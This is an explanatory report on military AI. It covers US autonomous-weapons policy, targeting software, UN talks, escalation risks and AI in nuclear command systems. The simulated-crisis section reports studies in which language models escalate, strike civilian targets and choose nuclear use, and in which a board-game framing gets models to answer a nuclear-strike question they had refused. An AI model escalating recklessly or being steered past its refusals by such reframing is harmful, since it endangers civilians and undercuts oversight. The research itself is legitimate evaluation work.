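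#### Review and exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that:

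- the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target
- the weapon can keep to its intended time and area
- lawyers have reviewed it
- before fielding, engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process for an urgent military need.

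Several kinds of weapon don't need this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The most important exemption for navies covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. A parallel exemption covers weapons defending uncrewed vessels and vehicles. These two exemptions apply only to weapons used against equipment ("materiel"), not people.

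There are good reasons for the exemption. A crew under missile attack has seconds to act, and the intended target has nobody on board. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the weapon still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review. Its weakness is that "materiel" describes only the intended target. If the computer labels a fighter with two aviators aboard as a missile, the exempt weapon will shoot at it.

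Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks, and noted that it did not radically change the original 2012 version. The directive's testing rules are nevertheless quite demanding. For instance, testers have to check a weapon again if machine learning changes its behaviour.

### Why target-list software falls outside

The directive applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover Maven. Suppose Maven proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a ship fires a cruise missile at the building's coordinates. The missile is semi-autonomous because the officer selected the target, so it needs no senior review. Under this rule, the least scrutiny goes to preparing the target file, which is the step most likely to introduce an error. The strike in Minab followed roughly this sequence.

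Extending the directive to Maven wouldn't necessarily help. Wood and colleagues distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support software because they fail in different ways. An autonomous weapon may attack something its commander never considered, while decision-support software can steer even a commander who considers everything, by how it frames the options or by encouraging action over waiting. An off switch doesn't prevent the software from influencing the commander in this way. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the congressional hearing that policymakers should pay less attention to how autonomous a system is. He would instead ask questions that apply to both Maven and a missile: whether the system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

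The Pentagon's guidelines for AI in general are six tenets of "responsible AI" set out in a 2021 memo. They encourage testing and monitoring but don't have the force of a department instruction. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten answers are weak evidence about the rest. The office that helps teach the guidelines was authorised to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

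### What changed in 2026

A Pentagon strategy memo in January called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". It tells the services to redesign their work around current AI, Military Times reports. The memo didn't replace the directive, which the Congressional Research Service still described as current policy in March.

In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of US targeting doctrine that may matter more. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the document describes current practice as humans initiating actions and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It also raises the possibility that US forces will need completely autonomous systems, while warning of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official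 replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the reply is compatible with the document's account of future systems.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. He wanted the update to speed up the adoption of AI while respecting the chain of command. He also ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, a possibility the Pentagon said it feared in its dispute with Anthropic. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy.

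Other approvals are getting faster. In a memo signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Moving quickly is reasonable for a base under drone attack, but 10 days leaves lawyers little time to question a supplier's test results.

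Congress has mostly required disclosure. Laws passed since 2023 require the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers, and submit an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Firmer limits have made less progress. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include safeguards in the annual defence bill. But Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of that bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, and it had not moved by the autumn, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

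### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. First, a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado as a missile and shot it down. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. That battery displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and it fired automatically once its crew had brought the launchers to ready.

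The directive dates from 2012, so it didn't apply to either battery, but its requirements are still a useful test. In the Tornado case a person approved the launch, which satisfies the simplest idea of human control. But both standards require operators to understand a weapon's limits, and this crew was poorly prepared to do so. The classification criteria were so broad that a jet returning to its base could match them, and a US Defense Science Board task force later found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The launch fell short of meaningful human control more directly, because one minute without good communications was too little time to discover the mistake.

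The Hornet case fails both standards more clearly. The directive requires displays to show operators which actions they must take and which the system will take. The crew apparently believed it was only preparing to fire when it gave what amounted to a launch order.

Yet Patriot would probably have been exempt from the directive's senior review because it is a supervised weapon that defends an occupied site against sudden attack. A treaty like the one the ICRC proposes would probably have allowed it too, with restrictions, because it is designed to attack missiles and aircraft rather than individual people. A minimum decision time wouldn't be a good solution either, because a two-minute rule, for example, would forbid a ship to defend itself against a missile that appears 84 seconds before impact.

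A limit on when crews may use the automatic mode would have helped more. The task force counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, and Iraq's air force did not fly. If batteries wrongly engaged only one friendly sortie in 10,000, they would still attack about four friendly aircraft. Commanders could have reserved automatic fire for heavy missile raids and required a check with headquarters at other times. Such a rule would exercise "appropriate" judgment and also limit the weapon's use as supporters of meaningful control want.

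### The UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a list of elements for a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. The review conference, held every five years, ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to write the instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding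 rules, and the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

Russia dragged out the talks to stop stricter limits, and the United States also opposed binding rules, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which relays reporting by the Guardian. LB.ua adds that more than 100 states wanted a treaty, and that Ukraine was among those supporting or willing to accept a protocol, although it is fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones. China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for the same talks, but its definition, weapons that nobody can stop once they start, would cover few real systems. India has argued that a binding treaty is premature.

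In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for an instrument. That is far more than the number reported to want a treaty at the Geneva talks, partly because "instrument" can also mean a political declaration. The United States launched such a declaration in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. Pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear launches are separate from these talks.

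### A new treaty or existing law

Supporters of a treaty argue that general duties are too vague for weapons whose users may not know what, when or where they will strike. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots in calling for negotiations with a deadline, before armed forces come to depend on these weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office also worries that armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons that hunt people. If Russia and the United States keep blocking consensus, other states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would not bind states that stay out, but it could discourage their allies and suppliers.

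One argument for relying on existing law is that it already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and guidance can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian deaths. A broad ban could prohibit missiles that check whether they have found the right ship. A treaty on weapons that attack without human approval also wouldn't have changed some of the worst recent errors, including the shots from Gettysburg and the strike on Minab, because people approved both. That is a good reason not to expect much from such a treaty, but it doesn't show that existing law is working, since the same law applied in Minab.

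Verification is a problem for both sides because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from outside whether a battery needs a person's approval to fire, a setting the crew can change with a switch. States could instead agree to keep records of each attack, including what the operator saw, how old the information was and how long the operator had to decide. Investigators could also use these records to judge a Patriot crew or the staff who approved a target in Maven. A government could require them of its own forces without waiting for an agreement in Geneva, though it would probably keep most of them secret.

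## How AI in command systems could cause escalation

When a warship opens fire, the captain of a rival ship must decide how to respond without knowing whether someone ordered the shot, the crew made a mistake or a program followed a rule. Many researchers worry that AI will speed up such decisions and make wars more likely to start or grow by mistake. The risk depends largely on how commanders use the time they save and on whether a person decides to shoot back. Language models have behaved aggressively in several simulated crises, but this is weaker evidence of how military staffs would behave with such models as advisers.

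### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Back to the Brink*, a report by the Dutch think tank HCSS, distinguishes vertical escalation, in which fighting becomes more intense, from horizontal escalation, in which it spreads to other places, times or domains. Sinking a ship after an exchange of warning shots is vertical escalation, while answering the shots with a cyberattack on a port is horizontal.

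Conflicts also escalate for different reasons. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), as Small Wars Journal summarises it, names three mechanisms, which analysts usually define along these lines:

- Deliberate escalation happens when one side means to raise the level of a conflict, as when a president orders a bombing campaign.
- Inadvertent escalation happens when one side misreads an action that the other did not mean as escalation. A navy might move destroyers towards a coast to protect merchant ships, and the other side might think it is preparing an attack.
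- Accidental escalation starts with something that no commander intended, such as a missile hitting the wrong ship.

HCSS's *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022) considers three ways Russia and the West could escalate unintentionally: an attack based on wrong intelligence, an accidental strike on NATO assets, and a strike on a command system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Software could contribute to any of them. For instance, a target list might describe a radar as part of ordinary air defence without recording that it also warns of nuclear attack.

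One crisis can involve several mechanisms of escalation. For example, an accidental shot might lead to deliberate retaliation. HCSS argues that escalation easily reinforces itself because not losing becomes a goal once a crisis has begun.

### The argument from speed

Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, went back to Cold War thinking to ask whether AI makes inadvertent escalation more likely. The usual argument that it does has four steps:

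1. AI shortens the time between detecting something and acting on it.
2. Faster decisions leave less time for checking.
3. Unchecked errors or misread signals lead to attacks, and the other side responds.
4. The other side's systems react just as quickly, and the exchange grows before anyone can stop it.

Software can speed up decisions without forcing commanders to act sooner. Suppose an unknown vessel will arrive in ten minutes. If software identifies it in one minute, instead of the six that staff would need by hand, commanders have nine minutes to deliberate instead of four. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defense secretary, who said AI can speed up commanders' decisions and also "improve the quality and accuracy of those decisions".

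The staff gain those five minutes only if the vessel's arrival sets the deadline. A headquarters trying to strike first sets its own deadline and can bring it forward. US doctrine encourages this. Drinkall describes the influence of John Boyd, an American strategist who saw combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that each side tries to complete faster than the other.

Less time for checking does less harm if there are fewer errors to catch, and better information can reduce their number. Suppose people mislabel 10 contacts in 1,000, and a three-minute check catches eight of them, so two errors get through. With software, the crew has only 20 seconds to check and catches a fifth of the errors. The software does at least as well if it mislabels no more than 2.5 contacts in 1,000. A good classifier might manage that in ordinary traffic. But ships and aircraft behave unusually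 in a crisis, and a model trained on ordinary traffic is more likely to mislabel them.

The best objection to the third step is historical. CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran did not attack the US fleet, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

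But leaders can also authorise an attack because of an error. On 4 August 1964 two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never happened. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress soon gave him wide powers to fight in Vietnam. Speed explains little of this mistake, because US leaders had enough time to check the reports. Within hours the patrol's commander had warned that many of them looked doubtful and had suggested a full evaluation before any further action, but US leaders went ahead with the strikes.

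The fourth step depends on how often one attack leads to another. If each attack provokes r further attacks on average, and r is below 1, a single mistaken attack leads to an expected total of

1 ÷ (1 − r)

attacks, including the first. That is 1.25 attacks if r is 0.2, 2 if it is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. Automation could raise r by removing people who would have held their fire. The objection is that ships' automatic modes mainly shoot at incoming threats, and shooting down a missile is not an attack on the ship that launched it. Two automatic defences would keep provoking each other only if each treated the other's defensive shots as attacks.

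### Two destroyers and an uncrewed boat

A hypothetical case shows how much each condition matters. Two rival destroyers, Blue and Red, are 8 kilometres apart in a strait, and both crews have enabled automatic defences. An uncrewed boat appears between them, 6 kilometres from Blue, and heads for Blue at 20 metres a second. It doesn't answer the radio. It is one of Red's survey boats, which has lost its control link and is following a preset route, but Blue's crew doesn't know this.

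Blue's crew has set a rule to engage any unidentified surface craft that is within 2 kilometres and closing faster than 15 metres a second. The boat meets these conditions after 200 seconds, and Blue automatically launches a missile. The missile travels at 600 metres a second and destroys the boat in just over three seconds, probably before Red's defences can identify the missile. Red's captain has lost a boat and seen a missile fly towards Red. Another missile could reach Red in 13 seconds, so a captain who believes an attack has begun has a strong reason to fire at once.

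The table changes one condition at a time.

| Change | Does Blue fire at the boat? | Does Red attack Blue? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, after 200 seconds | Red's captain decides, under great pressure |
| Blue's captain must approve the shot | Probably, up to 50 seconds later | Same as before |
| Red's crew switches off its automatic defences | Yes | Same as before |
| Blue steers out of the boat's path | Probably not | No reason to |
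| Red's captain radios that the boat is out of control | Perhaps | Unlikely, since Red expects the shot |
| Red has a rule to attack any ship that fires towards it | Yes | Yes, within seconds and with no further decision |
| The two navies exchanged fire that morning | Yes | Much more likely |

Requiring approval on Blue changes little because the boat stays silent and keeps coming during the extra 50 seconds, so the captain learns nothing new. Steering away would tell the captain more, since a lost boat will hold its course while an attacking one will probably turn to follow. If the captain decides within a minute and Blue then moves aside at 10 metres a second, it will be about 1.5 kilometres off the boat's path when the boat comes near. The boat's closing speed will then be too low to trigger the rule. But Blue may not have room to do this in a narrow strait full of fishing boats.

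After Blue fires, the outcome depends mostly on Red. The destroyers would start fighting without another human decision only if Red had an automatic rule to attack the ship that fired. If a person decides, the outcome depends on what that person thinks the shot meant. A working radio channel and a Red officer willing to admit losing control of a boat would therefore reduce the danger more than switching off both ships' automatic defences.

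The argument from speed also depends on the distance between the ships. If Red were 80 kilometres away, another missile would take more than two minutes to arrive, so Red's captain would have time to wait for a second launch before firing back. The argument is strongest when the ships are so close that waiting feels more dangerous than firing.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a simulated crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues built a game in which models lead invented nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Elbaum and Panter changed the instructions in that game (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025), and Drinkall adapted the game to study which targets models attack. Payne designed a separate game between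 two nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026).

| Study | Models | Scenarios | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4-Base | Eight nations over 14 turns, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack | 10 per model and scenario, 150 in all |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | The same game, starting from peace | 10 per setting |
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | Six nations in an air conflict over 14 turns, set in one of three regions | 30 per model, 90 in all |
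| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Seven types of nuclear crisis, some with a deadline | 21 games, 329 turns |

Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. A violent non-nuclear act scored 28, so offsetting it took 14 de-escalatory acts. Every model escalated at first, and none reduced its score significantly over the 14 turns. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of actions. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7%. These models date from 2023, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

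Simple changes can make a model much less aggressive. When Elbaum and Panter lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, the average escalation score fell by 48%. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the nuclear attacks stopped. But ten runs without one are still compatible with a nuclear attack in about a quarter of future runs. The study also didn't measure whether nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand could have scored well. And if adding 50 words to a prompt can make a model less aggressive, a staff officer who wants aggressive options can probably get them just as easily.

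Drinkall found that models sometimes attacked plainly civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. At least one such strike occurred in about 17% of runs with Gemini 2.5, a third with GPT-4o and 67% with Llama 3.1. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, based on past attacks, rose from 16.5 early in the game to 27.7 late in it. Strikes on plainly civilian targets were a small share of the models' actions. Even Llama 3.1 averaged only 3.5 per run, in which the six nations could take up to 252 actions. In a real crisis, though, one attack on a hospital could provoke retaliation.

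#### Nuclear use in almost every game

The most alarming results come from Payne, who reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and that no model ever chose even a minor concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option that a programmed accident escalated to all-out war.

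The rules help explain this, because the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating was therefore a reasonable way to try to win. The territory rule did not account for the cities, allies and trade that a real leader could lose.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines specified when a loss would become final but didn't reduce the model's time to think, so this result isn't clear support for the argument from speed. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

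A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

Part of the gap between the two studies arises because one measures nuclear use per choice and Payne's measures it per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of independent choices would do so at least once in almost half of such games. The rest of the gap probably reflects the rules, the different models and how each side reacted to the other's moves.

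Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were inconsistent. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model chose a nuclear option in some answers but not in others, so two officers who asked the same model the same question could get very different advice. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Countries' nuclear policies differ, so this gap isn't necessarily bias.

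Wording can also affect how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study also found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

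### Comparing the models with people

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same crisis, which resembles the strait case. A US carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and an AI-enabled weapon misfires and kills some of their crews. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams, running 80 games for each version of the experiment.

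Telling the human teams that the weapon was more accurate, or its crew better trained, had no significant effect on their choices, but whether China then tried to escalate or keep the status quo did have one. This fits the strait case, where the other side's intentions matter more than the details of the weapon. However, each comparison had only about 24 teams per group. If 50% of one group and 75% of the other had chosen to fire, a test of that size would have missed the difference more than half the time.

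The newer models behaved less like people than the oldest one did. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Human teams that began with de-escalation turned aggressive in the second round 65% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. The simulated discussions contained almost no disagreement. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the simulated teams did, so the models are poor substitutes for a particular admiral or president.

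Heavily computerised wargames had a similar problem long before language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a history of early US games in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues note that people in comparable games tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. Human players are also an imperfect guide to behaviour in a real crisis, because they know that nobody will die in the game.

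None of these experiments gave a model's advice to a military staff and measured how the staff used it. The effect on decisions would depend on how often the staff followed the advice. Suppose a staff would choose force in 40% of crises and its model recommends force in 60%. If the staff follow the model in a fifth of their disagreements, whether it recommends force or restraint, they would choose force in only 44% of crises. The effect could be larger if automation bias led the staff to defer more often, or if the model listed the options before anyone else had considered them. A good experiment would randomly assign staffs to work with or without a model in the same crisis.

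The simulations are still useful for finding faults. If a model gives contradictory advice or proposes bombing a hospital in a game, its buyers have a reason to test it further before a headquarters uses it. Good behaviour in a game is much weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a headquarters, because different instructions could change its behaviour.

### Chinese concerns about escalation

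Some of the Chinese defence writers whose articles CSET analysed also worry that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war. They were writing mainly for a Chinese professional audience, so their concern is probably sincere and not just a diplomatic position. That doesn't mean the PLA has adopted their advice.

The PLA's centralised command could make escalation less likely or more likely. A captain who has to ask a distant headquarters before firing at another ship will respond more slowly, and the delay could stop a mistaken exchange from growing. But if the PLA uses software to make up for officers whose judgement it doesn't trust, it may remove some of the people who could recognise a mistake. Red's captain in the strait might guess that the lost boat had caused the shot, while a program ashore that received only the missile's track would have no data linking the shot to the boat.

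A model's behaviour seems hard to predict from its developer's nationality. Jensen and colleagues found that two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, were among the most likely to choose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, while another Chinese model, ERNIE, was the least likely.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran provides little evidence that AI causes accidental or inadvertent escalation. The United States began the war with a planned attack, and Iran widened it by striking US bases around the Gulf, which looks like deliberate horizontal escalation. Leaders could have ordered both the attack and the strikes without AI.

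AI may have affected how intense the war became, since a headquarters without Maven might have struck fewer targets each day. It is unclear whether the faster pace of strikes made Iran fight harder or left it less able to fight. By Central Command's count, Iranian launches fell sharply in the first month, but Iran kept attacking US forces.

The strike on the school in Minab is the most obvious case in which an error could have caused escalation, but Iran was already at war, and there seems to be no public evidence that it launched any particular attack because of the strike. The conflict also provides no evidence of how two fast targeting systems would react to each other, because Iran isn't known to have anything comparable to Maven.

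Evidence that AI prevented escalation would be even harder to find. If software correctly identified a fishing boat and a crew held its fire, neither navy would have much reason to announce it.

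## Nuclear missile forces

A president who launches ballistic missiles in response to a false alarm can't recall them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems that warn of a nuclear attack, help leaders decide on a response and carry their orders. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the US version consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

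Machine learning seems to play a small part in nuclear missile forces so far. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, although the Pentagon is still adding AI to the cyber defences of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems.

### From warning to launch order

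| Function | What AI does or might do | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | Report an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one |
| Assessment | Estimate how many missiles are coming, from where and at what | Make a test or a small launch look like an all-out attack |
| Planning | Update target lists and match weapons to targets | Give a leader an option that kills far more people than it states |
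| Decision | Summarise the options or, in principle, order a launch | Push a leader towards launching, or launch without one |
| Transmission | Route orders around damaged links and detect intruders | Delay or block a genuine order |

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Infrared satellites can detect its exhaust within a minute or so, but ground radars can't detect it until it rises above their horizon, often ten minutes or more later. A president who wants to launch before incoming missiles land may have ten minutes or less to decide.

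AI is best established in early warning. Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that parts of NC3 already use it, mainly for early warning and signals processing. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the systems into which China has integrated AI. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) describes older AI techniques as already present in nuclear-armed states' systems, and deep learning as a larger and different problem.

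Assessment relies on conventional mathematics, but small errors matter. For a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres, an error of one degree in its measured heading moves the predicted impact point by about 110 kilometres, which can be enough to mistake an attack on missile silos for an attack on a city.

On planning, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) treats "adaptive targeting" as a separate subsystem. Adaptive targeting means revising targets as a war develops, so it would draw on the same kind of records that a conventional headquarters uses, including outdated ones like the label on the school in Minab.

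US officers interviewed for The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* want AI to speed up decisions and transmit orders securely. They insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. Because launch crews check codes, an order corrupted in transmission is more likely to stop a launch than to cause one.

The Soviet Union came closer to automating the decision. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, could under certain conditions pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator if an attack had destroyed the leadership, though a person still had to act. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz warn that a state might automate launches to make its threats more believable, since its leader could no longer back down. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* describes their experiment, which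 used a hypothetical Russian threat to launch a nuclear strike on NATO over Estonia. When the threat was automated rather than controlled by people, British citizens were over 13% more likely to believe it, and members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Only a little over 100 members took part, so the 9% difference could easily be due to chance.

### Petrov's false alarm

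Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

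The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a malfunction. An officer might at first think an attack and a malfunction equally likely. If a real attack would start with so few missiles one time in 100, and a malfunction would show so few half the time, the odds against an attack rise to 50 to 1.

Petrov's case shows that a person with some context and a few minutes to think can stop an error from going further up the chain of command. It doesn't establish the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war, because he had no authority to launch and the leaders above him might also have waited for radar confirmation. It also doesn't show how often people catch such errors. Another officer on the same shift might have passed the warning on as genuine, and Petrov said he had been far from certain.

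Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles could have failed in a different false alarm. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the US warning centre, which then displayed a massive Soviet attack. The large number of missiles made the attack look real by his reasoning. Officers discovered the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no missiles. A fixed rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would have caught both this error and the one Petrov faced, so neither case proves that only human intuition could have caught them.

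### When AI could reduce false alarms

The case for using AI in missile warning is reasonable because its main job would be to identify harmless events, such as reflected sunlight, wildfires and civilian rocket launches. Satellites record these often, so a network could learn to recognise them. Nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack, but test launches show what missile exhaust looks like.

The benefit of a more accurate warning system depends on how officers respond to its alarms. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack in a given year is one in 1,000, and the old system produces one serious false alarm a year. The chance that any alarm is real is then about 0.1%. If AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years, that chance rises to about 1%, so 99 alarms in 100 are still false. But officers who have gone years without a false alarm may find the next one much more convincing. If they used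 to believe 1% of false alarms and now believe more than 10%, they will act on more false alarms than before, even though the system produces a tenth as many.

Developers would also have to test the network on recordings they hadn't used for training, and keep it separate from the radar's software so that one fault couldn't produce both warnings. Governments would have to use any time saved for checking. The Federation's workshop participants were more worried about outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about those people can validate without time pressure. Finally, commanders would have to avoid using a more sensitive detector to react to weaker signals.

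Some false alarms can be prevented with simpler tools than machine learning. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a research rocket rising from Norway, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crew. A program that matched launch notices to radar tracks could have prevented the alarm.

### Could learned detection find missile submarines?

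A government can risk distrusting a warning if it knows that some of its missiles will survive an attack. Submarines give the United States, Russia, Britain and France most of that assurance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists the erosion of this "assured second-strike capability" among the hazards of AI.

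Water hides submarines well. Because seawater conducts electricity, it absorbs radio waves, whose strength falls to about 37% over a depth in metres of roughly

503 ÷ √(conductivity × frequency)

In seawater with a typical conductivity of 4 siemens per metre, a very low frequency radio wave of 20,000 hertz falls to about 37% of its strength every 1.8 metres. Navies can use such frequencies to send orders to a submarine near the surface, but a radar wave fades within about a centimetre. Magnetic sensors work through water, but a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it ten times as far away takes a sensor a thousand times as sensitive. A slow submarine a hundred metres down also raises the surface above it by a few millimetres at most, among waves a metre or more high.

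Sound travels much further, so navies mostly listen for submarines. In the simplest case, its intensity falls with the square of distance, so hearing a submarine ten times as far away takes a hundredfold gain. Combining 100 underwater microphones provides at most that gain, and a submarine that is 100 times quieter cancels it. Layers of warm and cold water can also hide a submarine.

Processing can extract a weak signal from noise, but statistics limits how weak the signal can be. For a known signal in ordinary random noise, no detector, including a neural network, can outperform a conventional method called a matched filter. A network can help when engineers can't describe the signal or the noise accurately, which is often the case in a sea full of ships, whales and storms, but it can't recover a sound that never reached the microphone. In the Finnish study, the learned classifier failed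 because the sonar data was poor.

Machine learning would help more with false alarms. Suppose a submarine patrols 10 million square kilometres of ocean and each sensor can detect it within 10 kilometres. Covering the area takes about 32,000 sensors. If each gives one false alarm a month, the network produces more than 1,000 a day, too many for aircraft to investigate. A classifier that rejected 99% of them would leave about ten a day. Someone would still have to build, power and connect 32,000 sensors, or four times as many if each had a range of only 5 kilometres.

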